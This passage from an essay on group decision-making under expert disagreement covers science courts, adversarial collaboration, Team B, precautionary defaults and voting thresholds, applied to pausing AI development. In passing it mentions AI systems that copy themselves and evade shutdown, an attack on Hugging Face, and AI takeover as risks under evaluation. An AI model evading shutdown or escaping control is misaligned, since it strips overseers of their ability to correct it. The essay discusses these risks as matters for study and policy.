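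The most formal version is the *science court*. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist, first suggested something like it in 1967, and a presidential task force he chaired proposed a trial run in 1976. *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) sets out a procedure for establishing the facts behind a controversial public decision. The organisers first separate the factual questions from the policy questions. A case manager for each side then submits statements of fact, and the opposing case manager may challenge any of them. Unchallenged statements go into the record. The two sides argue about the rest, with cross-examination, before judges who are established scientists in neighbouring fields and have no part in the dispute. The judges give an opinion on each challenged statement. They can find one side or both wrong, or find that the evidence can't settle the matter and say whether more research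 would.

Kantrowitz's judges would rule on facts and recommend nothing. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* describes a version in which they also make recommendations, which would let scientists weigh harms and benefits, as Kantrowitz wanted to prevent. An AI company's board could ask such judges whether a model can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, but not whether to pause. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the broader kind of question to a panel of ordinary citizens. The science court never became an institution. Minnesota's governor proposed one in 1977 for a fight over a high-voltage power line, but the parties could not agree on its terms.

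In the last form, *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand what result would change each of their minds. There is no judge, though a neutral moderator often helps settle disputes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea after tiring of the usual exchange of hostile critiques and replies. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) retells this history and argues for more such collaborations. They seldom produce a clear winner. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had taken part, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed and 24% that nobody's had. Another 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

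| Form | Who sets the question | Who argues | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team and blue team | Usually the plan's owner | Assigned attackers and defenders | Usually the plan's owner |
| Devil's advocacy | The group | One assigned critic | The group |
| Dialectical inquiry | The group | Two halves with opposed assumptions | The whole group, by agreement |
| Science court | The organisers, after removing policy questions | A case manager for each side | Scientists from neighbouring fields |
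| Adversarial collaboration | The opponents, jointly | The opponents | The evidence, on terms agreed beforehand |

The science court is the only one of these five with a built-in neutral panel. A board that wants one for a red-team exercise has to add it.

### What experiments show about organised dissent

In a 1986 experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategic problem. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and some talked until they reached consensus. The first two methods produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted their group's decision more readily, and were keener to work together again, which might matter to directors who have to carry out a decision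 together for years.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method did better than the average of their own members working alone. This suggests that the methods get better results by drawing out what individuals know and would otherwise keep to themselves.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who heard no criticism. This doesn't show whether an assigned critic is as good as a real one, which is what a board whose experts already disagree wants to know.

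Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates in an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People in groups of four considered how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant read arguments that she believed came from the other three members, but the experimenters had written them all. Two of the others agreed with her that the sum should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When the third disagreed, the participant learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's words were identical in both versions. When participants wrote down their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held.

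A possible objection was that participants couldn't tell what the devil's advocate really believed. So Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested three kinds of advocate: one who held the assigned view, one who held the opposite view, and one whose real view nobody knew. They also counted and graded participants' solutions, rather than only their thoughts. A sincere minority did better than all three, even the advocate who believed the assigned argument, so the role itself seems to weaken the effect.

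Studies of employees and managers, not just students, support these findings. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, ran a similar comparison with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that favoured their preferred option. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested the three group methods on fast-rising middle managers, and both conflict methods again beat consensus. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business simulation with students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies in the best long-term position, and participants also liked it best, unlike in the 1986 study.

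These studies differ in important ways from a board deciding on a dangerous technology. The groups were small, the cases were short, and nobody's job or reputation depended on the answer. The researchers could also grade the recommendations, which is seldom possible in decisions about a catastrophe. Findings from real teams are less encouraging. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of working teams and found that teams with more disagreement about the task tended to perform worse, and the link was stronger for complex work. Failing teams may argue because they are failing, so this doesn't prove that argument does harm. The link was weaker where disagreement about the work had not turned into personal dislike, which is a reason to have rules and a moderator.

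When a board faces a real split, the experiments support inviting people who believe the positions they argue. A devil's advocate is more useful when all the advisers agree and there is no real opponent to invite.

### Two camps on AI risk argue for eight weeks

Sincere opponents don't necessarily persuade each other, however. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave very different chances of AI wiping out humanity. Neither group changed the other's estimates much. Some critics thought the two sides had barely engaged, so Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues set up a longer adversarial collaboration, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It took place in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, and was the most careful attempt to have opponents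 on AI risk persuade each other.

The organisers recruited eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and eleven "concerned" participants (mostly AI safety researchers). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator. The participants summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. They usually looked for questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four.

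The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. The sceptics' arguments accounted for only a small part of this small change.

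If anything, the project's setup favoured the concerned camp. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, funded the project, and the foundation's staff suggested participants for the concerned camp and reading for the sceptics. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI-risk experts, but the sceptics' views hardly changed.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because in a closing survey each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned camp's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own main argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Multiplying small probabilities together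 gives a tiny risk if you start from the sceptics' premise, but can give a large one if you start from the concerned camp's.

The camps agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned camp put it at 40%. They differed greatly on speed. The concerned camp expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median date of 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The concerned camp gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted evidence of a dangerous system in the real world. *Why They Disagree*, a later analysis of podcast debates on AI, similarly traces the split over existential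 risk mainly to premises about cause and effect.

### A test that changes the decision

The participants found it hard to think of a question that would be settled before 2030 and bring the camps closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Several popular questions, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year, had no informational value for the median person in either camp.

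Some of this follows from arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that her estimate will later rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a confident sceptic will rate any test as unlikely to raise her estimate that much, however open-minded she is.

Closing the gap isn't the board's aim, though, and a crux can be valuable without doing it. Suppose a board put these medians into the earlier numerical example, in which delay is the better choice when the pooled risk is above 4%. (The example's loss figure is far too small for human extinction, so only the comparison between rows means anything.)

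| Medians used | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project: 0.10% and 25% | 12.6%, delay | 1.8%, proceed |
| End of the project: 0.12% and 20% | 10.1%, delay | 1.7%, proceed |
| If evaluators find the dangerous abilities: 1% and 25% | 13.0%, delay | 5.5%, delay |
| If they don't by the end of 2030: 0.10% and 22.8% | 11.4%, delay | 1.7%, proceed |

Eight weeks of argument would not have changed the board's position, and its decision would still have depended on the pooling rule. The METR question, however, could change the decision of a board using the geometric mean. If the evaluators found those abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, and the board would switch from proceeding to delaying even though the camps would remain 24 points apart. A board using the ordinary average would delay whatever the evaluators found. Organisers of an adversarial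 collaboration should therefore ask the board beforehand what would change its decision, and have the camps look for ways to test for it.

The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%, so the result will also be some evidence about which camp understands AI better.

The exercise is now old by AI standards, and most of its questions remain open until 2030. The closest thing to a later round is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked the earlier tournament's forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress, which gives a board little reason to prefer either camp. A new round would have better evidence to discuss, because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is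 much closer to the real-world evidence the sceptics asked for than anything they had in 2023. The panel could start by asking the sceptics how the attack affected their estimates.

Some sceptics also thought the camps' disagreement mattered less than it seemed. One wrote that policy should be the same whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, since both were far too high. A board would want to know whether the disagreement affects its decision before spending eight weeks on it.

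### Team B

The best-known attempt to settle a government dispute with rival teams began in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the White House, suspected that the CIA was underrating the Soviet threat. At the board's urging, CIA director George H. W. Bush gave three outside teams the same secret evidence that the agency's own analysts, Team A, were using. Two of the outside teams studied technical questions about missile accuracy and air defences. The third, which most people mean by "Team B", assessed the Soviet Union's strategic objectives.

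There was a sensible case for bringing in outsiders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to Team B, says that US analysts suffered from rivalry between agencies and tended to look at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Outsiders would probably notice such problems more easily than the analysts themselves.

The trouble was the choice of outsiders. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the leader was Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia. Those present included William Van Cleave, Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham, and Pipes hoped to add Paul Nitze. They were well informed, and well known for taking a dark view of Soviet intentions. The arms control official Paul Warnke later wrote that the panel consisted entirely of people who "made careers of viewing the Soviet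 menace with alarm", as Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* records. Nobody recruited a third team to argue that the CIA was overrating the threat, and no neutral panel judged between the two teams.

Team B reported that the CIA had been too complacent, and newspapers reported its conclusions before the end of the year. Some of its forecasts were badly wrong. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235.

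With no judge to settle it, the argument about Team B continued. In a draft assessment in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an intelligence official was still trying to decide whether to revere the report, discard it or make some use of it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) included separate views from three senators alongside the committee's findings.

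Warnke accepted that outsiders might usefully assess what weapons the Soviets had, but thought an "independent" analysis of their objectives was bound to fail. Kantrowitz limited his court to facts for a similar reason. Evidence can settle how accurate a missile is, but each team had much more room to find what it expected when judging Soviet intentions. The same would be true of teams judging the intentions of a rival AI company or a foreign government.

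### A climate red team with no blue team

In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a public red-team exercise for climate science. A red team would write a critique of a major scientific assessment, a blue team would reply, and a commission would moderate. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, took up the idea, but the White House stopped it. Many climate scientists objected that their work already went through hostile review by other scientists, and that a staged contest would make a small minority look like half the field.

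In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright did something narrower, hand-picking five scientists, Koonin among them, for a "Climate Working Group". Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next national climate assessment (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*, 2026). In July the group published a report questioning how severe global warming would be. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency then cited the report to justify repealing the agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for regulating them.

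This was a red team without the rest of the procedure. The group met in private, no blue team replied before publication, and no independent panel compared the two sides. Scientists who disagreed had to respond from outside the process, after an official had already used the report.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over the Department of Energy's climate working group under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires panels advising federal agencies to hold open meetings and have a balance of viewpoints. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the law covered the group, but he found no irreparable injury and refused an immediate injunction, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The government later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered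 it to hand over the group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the department had broken the law. Friedman noted in The New York Times that the department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or balance the panel's views. Young ruled on how the department had assembled its advice, not on whether the five scientists were right.

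### Does equal time create false balance?

Both episodes seem to support the main objection to organised argument, that it creates *false balance*. Two teams given equal time look equally credible, even if one speaks for nearly every expert and the other for a handful. People who want to delay regulation or speed up work on a weapon don't need to win the debate if they can convince the public that experts are divided.

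Defenders of the approach reply that neutral judges and fair rules for choosing the advocates prevent this. Team B and the Climate Working Group aren't fair tests of that claim, because neither had either safeguard. They show what happens when the people who want a particular answer also pick the critics. There is little direct evidence that the safeguards would work, because no full science court ever sat.

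The climate case shows that requiring balance and openness by law is not enough, because the judge's final ruling came about six months after the report appeared. A board can avoid that delay by refusing to hear evidence until the selection rules have been followed. It could let each camp choose its own advocates, so that neither has to rely on a weak one chosen by its opponents, and let each reject a limited number of proposed judges. It could also refuse to read either side's report until the other side's reply is attached.

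Kantrowitz's procedure offers some protection against weak cases because the judges rule on one statement at a time. A camp with a poor case will find this harder than a televised debate, because it has to put specific claims in writing and the judges will reject them. The judges can also say how much of the evidence each side explains, which equal speaking time hides.

False balance is also a bigger worry in some disputes than in others. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a two-sided format misrepresents the field. Nobody has established comparable agreement on whether AI will escape human control, so a board that heard only one camp to avoid false balance would be treating an open dispute as settled.

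Finding neutral judges for AI would be difficult even if everyone acted in good faith. Experts in a neighbouring field may have no stake in the outcome and still favour one side's kind of evidence. A mathematician might accept a long theoretical argument that a statistician would dismiss for lack of data, and much of the disagreement between the camps in 2023 came from that difference. Before the hearing, the board should ask prospective judges what evidence they would consider adequate, and appoint people who give different answers.

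Such a panel might well report that the evidence can't settle the question, particularly if the feared disaster has never happened. Under Kantrowitz's scheme that is a valid finding, and the judges can also say what research would help, but someone still has to decide whether the work continues in the meantime.

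## Fix the default: stop unless shown safe, or proceed unless shown harmful

A *default rule* settles in advance whether work continues or stops when the board can't agree or the evidence is inconclusive. A *burden of proof* determines which side has to persuade the board, and to what standard. A precautionary board stops the work unless someone shows that it is safe enough, and a permissive board lets it continue unless someone shows that it is too harmful.

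The choice of default can matter more than anything the experts say. Suppose the board in the numerical example will depart from its default only if it is 95% confident that it should. To proceed, a precautionary board then needs to be 95% sure that camp A is right. To delay, a permissive board needs to be 95% sure that camp B is right. If confidence in camp B is between 5% and 95%, the precautionary board delays and the permissive board proceeds on the same evidence.

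### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution point to past mistakes. For years regulators discounted warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known attempts to prevent such mistakes. The 1992 Rio Declaration bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

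The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for the conditions under which extreme caution is reasonable. Suppose option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the odds. Most people would take B. They are following the *maximin* rule, which is to compare the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Gardiner, adapting the political philosopher John Rawls, recommends the rule only when four things are true:

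- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option;
- the other options could end in something unacceptable;
- the threat is realistic.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, offers a more flexible principle. Under it, a board must never treat uncertainty as a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The board then matches three things to each other: the harm it wants to avoid, the evidence it requires, and the precaution it will take. Steel adds that a board may not recommend a precaution that its own rule would also condemn, and that it should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

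The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has sharply criticized precaution, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends it for two kinds of harm. He argues that regulators should be willing to give something up to keep their options open when a harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood. A board that delays can still proceed next year, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. He also calls for special precautions against catastrophic harms, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected loss from them.

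Precaution also affects who looks for evidence. A company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to test it. As the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out, if the company can carry on until somebody else proves harm, it may prefer not to find out whether its product is harmful.

Several writers have applied these arguments to AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions. Tokson argues that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, and that maximin reasoning supports doing the same for AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) proposes requiring developers of human-level AI to show that the risks are manageable, but does not call for a ban.

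### The case for permission

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people mostly learn to be safe by taking risks and correcting their mistakes. Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began, Wildavsky (1979) defended his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in a letter titled *Trial Without Error*. He wrote that the accident had not refuted the thesis, because accidents show that risk is part of life. He used "trial without error" to describe the approach he opposed, which was letting people try something only after they have shown that nothing will go wrong.

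Under such a rule, nobody makes the small mistakes that teach people how to avoid large ones. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky therefore prefers resilience, which includes learning from errors, to trying to predict every danger. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* describes the process as many people making small forays into the unknown, where some come to harm and everyone else learns where the hazard is.

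Restrictions can also make people less safe. Contemporary Thinkers, describing Wildavsky's work, explains that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record may lead manufacturers to replace it with one that nobody understands. If the law requires today's safest practice, nobody can try out a safer one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* adds Wildavsky's example of jogging, which is risky at the time but tends to make people healthier, and the slogan "wealthier is healthier". If people in richer societies live longer, a rule that slows growth also shortens some lives.

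If a treatment would save 10,000 people a year, delaying it for a year means 10,000 people die, but no one can identify them. Their deaths are as permanent as deaths from an accident. Sunstein concedes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If a board cites irreversibility as a reason to avoid accidental deaths, it must also consider it for deaths caused by delay.

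Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that regulators can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns how AI systems behave. Howell would write rules for particular uses instead of for AI in general. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from liberty also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

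The two sides are closer than they sound. Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and Gardiner applies maximin only when being cautious means giving up little that people value. They disagree about technologies that offer very large benefits but might also cause a catastrophe, which is how many experts describe AI.

### Worst cases and regrets

A board can use either maximin or *minimax regret* to decide without choosing between the camps' probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and minimax regret means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to the numerical example, using the expected loss if each camp is right.

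| Option | Camp A right | Camp B right | Worst expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Delay | 1.025 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.975 |

Delaying leads to a regret of 1.025 − 0.05 = 0.975 units if camp A is right, while proceeding leads to a regret of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 units if camp B is right. Both rules therefore favour delay. Minimising expected loss also favours delay if camp B has more than about 39% of the weight.

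The agreement doesn't last if waiting becomes more costly.

| Loss from a year's delay | Worst case favours | Regret favours | Weight on camp B needed for delay under expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Delay (3.5 against 5) | Delay (0.975 against 1.5) | More than 39% |
| 2 units | Delay (4.5 against 5) | Proceed (1.975 against 0.5) | More than 80% |
| 3 units | Proceed (5.5 against 5) | Proceed (2.975 against 0) | No weight is enough |

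*(The first number in each bracket is for delay.)*

If the loss from a delay were 3 units, even camp B would proceed, and if it were less than 0.025 units, even camp A would wait. So the board needs a default only if the loss is between 0.025 and 2.5 units, and narrowing down that figure may be easier than settling the dispute about catastrophe.

The regret rule also depends on probabilities more than it seems to. With two camps and two options, a board that uses it to stay neutral between camps A and B always makes the same choice as one that gives each camp a 50% chance of being right. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal, since by assumption nobody has any reason to think they are.

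Worst-case reasoning has a different problem, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but scientists disagree about whether it would work, or whether the lake will recover or die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water as −5. The worst outcome is −17, which happens if people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway. Under maximin, people should therefore do nothing. Under minimax regret, they should add the chemical, because the most they could regret is 5 for adding it needlessly or in vain, compared with 7 for failing to save a lake they could have saved. Hansson sides with maximin, and others prefer minimax regret because it counts the benefits that caution gives up.

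The board's delay resembles the iron acetate, because it only halves the risk. If "worst case" means the worst possible event, proceeding could lose 50 units, and delaying could lose 51 if the catastrophe happens anyway, so strict maximin favours proceeding. It favoured delay in the earlier table only because "worst case" meant the gloomier camp's forecast. Regret over events still favours delay, since the largest possible regret is 1 unit for delaying and 49 for proceeding. It would favour delay even if the delay itself lost 3 units. Before a board agrees to plan for the worst, it should ask which of these three tests its advisers mean.

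### How much proof to ask for

Expected loss also implies a standard of proof. If a board should delay when its confidence in camp B exceeds 39%, it should proceed when its confidence in camp A exceeds 61%. A precautionary board that insists on 95% confidence in camp A will sometimes delay even when, by its own figures, proceeding has the lower expected loss. If it were 90% confident in camp A, its expected loss would be about 0.55 units from proceeding and 1.27 from delaying, yet it would delay. If the 50 units already reflect how bad a catastrophe would be, the board has counted that severity twice. A permissive board that was 90% confident in camp B and still proceeded would make the opposite mistake, with an expected loss of 4.5 units instead of 3.25.

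A board can still have good reasons to set a higher standard. It may distrust its figures, or want to push a developer to run tests. Toxicologists openly use such a margin. They commonly divide a dose that does no harm to animals by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people, and they can replace that factor when better evidence arrives. A board could likewise write down its margin, the reason for it, and the evidence that would reduce it.

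### A voting threshold is also a default

Many boards have a default they never discussed, because their voting rule sets one. If a board of nine needs six votes to authorise a project, a five-to-four split stops it. If the board needs six votes to halt a project, the same split lets it continue. In 2012 the NSABB voted 12 to 6 for publishing a disputed bird-flu paper, a majority that would have been enough under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule.

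In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) showed that when committee members want the same thing but make mistakes, raising the number of votes needed to approve a project reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections.

| Votes needed to approve | Harmful projects approved | Good projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | about 1 in a billion |
| 5 (majority) | 0.09% | 0.09% |
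| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 (any member can veto) | about 1 in a billion | 61% |

The 61% is the chance that at least one of the nine members makes a mistake (1 − 0.9⁹). If any one member can authorise a project, the board is as likely to approve a harmful project as a board with a single-member veto is to block a good one. Majority voting makes far fewer errors in total than either rule.

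Which threshold is best depends on the stakes and on how common harmful projects are. In this example an approving vote is nine times as likely for a good project as for a harmful one, and a rejecting vote is nine times as likely for a harmful one. Moving one member from "no" to "yes" therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 81. Sah and Stiglitz's formula compares

(share of harmful projects × loss from approving one) / (share of good projects × gain from approving one).

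Five votes are best if this ratio is between 1/9 and 9, six if it is between 9 and 729, and seven if it is between 729 and 59,049. Suppose approving a harmful project loses 50 units and blocking a good one loses 1. If half of all projects are harmful, the ratio is 50 and the board should require six votes. Five votes are best if one in ten is harmful, and four are enough if one in a thousand is. Giving every member a veto makes sense only when the ratio is above about 4.8 million.

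Real boards do worse than the table because their members read the same briefing and often hear the same experts, so their mistakes are not independent. Suppose a misleading briefing fools all nine members on one harmful project in twenty. Suppose also that their other mistakes are independent, and rare enough to keep each member's error rate at 10%. A majority then approves about 5% of harmful projects instead of 0.09%. Requiring all nine votes for approval would not help, since the same briefing has fooled everyone. The board would do better to send two members to different sources.

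Group pressure has a similar effect. If the chair speaks first and the other eight members defer, the board is wrong as often as the chair alone, 10% of the time. That is over a hundred times the error rate of a majority vote when members vote independently. Fear of blame can also push every member the same way. Drug regulators may expect more blame for approving a drug that kills patients than for holding back a useful one, so they all lean towards rejection. Members can limit deference by writing down their votes before the discussion, as experts do with their first estimates in an elicitation.

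Members should still share their evidence. If each knows something different, pooling what they know will usually give a better answer than counting votes. But if nine members base their votes on the same piece of evidence, the board risks counting it nine times.

### When any one laboratory can go ahead

A board's voting rule settles only what its own organisation does. If several laboratories can each release a dangerous technology, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful projects even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas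 of farmland.

If a project does net harm equal to one standard deviation of the laboratories' errors in judging it, each laboratory has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. With four laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it rises as more join. Good projects nearly always go ahead, because at least one laboratory sees their value.

A laboratory can correct for this without consulting the others by asking what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, if there is only one laboratory, it should go ahead if it thinks the project has any positive value. With two laboratories, each should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least one standard deviation. Alternatively, the laboratories could hold a majority vote and obey the result even if they still disagree,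 which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Deciding who gets a vote is awkward. If only those able to carry out the project can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought it a bad idea and never built the means to do it. An AI company that gave up frontier training for safety reasons would have no vote on whether its competitors should continue. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the most optimistic country can then go ahead alone, as the most optimistic laboratory could have.

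The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one participant can block something good, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. For example, one AI company that thinks a joint pause is a mistake can ruin it by carrying on.

Critics answer that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The historical record also can't include a case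 of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

### Can precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of precaution leads "in no direction at all" because regulation, inaction and everything in between create some risk to health or the environment. A rule that forbids risky steps therefore forbids all of them. The numerical example shows the same problem with a rule, discussed by the philosopher Martin Peterson, that removes any option with a non-zero chance of a catastrophic outcome. The board would have to reject both options, because proceeding carries such a chance and delay leaves a risk of between 0.05% and 5%.

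Precautions can themselves create catastrophic risks. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes this point about measures to stop global warming, and Amodei makes a similar one about a pause that lets authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein criticized a version that is easy to refute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harms from acting and from not acting are seldom equal. Steel goes further and rules out any precaution that the principle itself would condemn. Under Steel's procedure, a board first names the harm it wants to avoid, then adopts the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle doesn't also condemn the precaution.

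Suppose an AI company's board rejects any option that might cause a permanent loss of human freedom. If a credible story is enough evidence, the board must reject both racing, because the AI might take over, and pausing, because a dictatorship might win the race. It must then require stronger evidence, such as an incident or an experiment, until only one threat qualifies. That works if one threat has better support. If the evidence for both is about equally good, the board can't use this rule to choose and has to compare the threats' probabilities.

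Sunstein's later objection, in *‘We simply do not know’*, is harder to answer. Gardiner's conditions assume that caution gives up little of value, and hardly anyone would dispute maximin in that case. With AI, Sunstein argues, removing the worst risks would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, but Sunstein says that example now looks "badly out of date". One reply is that some outcomes are so terrible that no gain can make up for them, but a board that accepts this must explain why it would not delay forever.

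Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic doesn't make maximin usable when experts are split, because they often disagree about whether the threat is realistic. If the board counts a threat as realistic when its probability is above, say, 0.1%, it needs the probability estimates that maximin was supposed to avoid.

### When the first error is final

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and recognise what went wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this to AI. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a developer that plans to stop just short of the danger may overshoot it. On this view, governments should set conservative limits well in advance, because there may be no chance to correct them later.

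A follower of Wildavsky can accept that some errors are irreversible and still doubt that they come without warning. The attack on Hugging Face was an error people survived, and it helped change Amodei's mind. If AI research had stopped in 2023, that evidence would not exist. This argument has merit, but one useful warning doesn't guarantee another. An escaped virus may spread widely before anyone notices the leak, and an AI system able to take over the internet might do so on its first attempt.

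Boards could share the burden of proof between the two sides, as Arcuri proposes. Under that proposal, those who want to restrict an activity must give some evidence that it could cause serious or irreversible harm, and its supporters must provide information about it before they get approval. A board could be more specific and require opponents to describe a credible way the activity could cause an irreversible loss. Supporters would then have to show that people could survive the worst likely failure of the next trial and repair the damage. That is easier to show for one experiment in a sealed laboratory than for a whole technology.

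## Proceed in steps, with conditions fixed in advance

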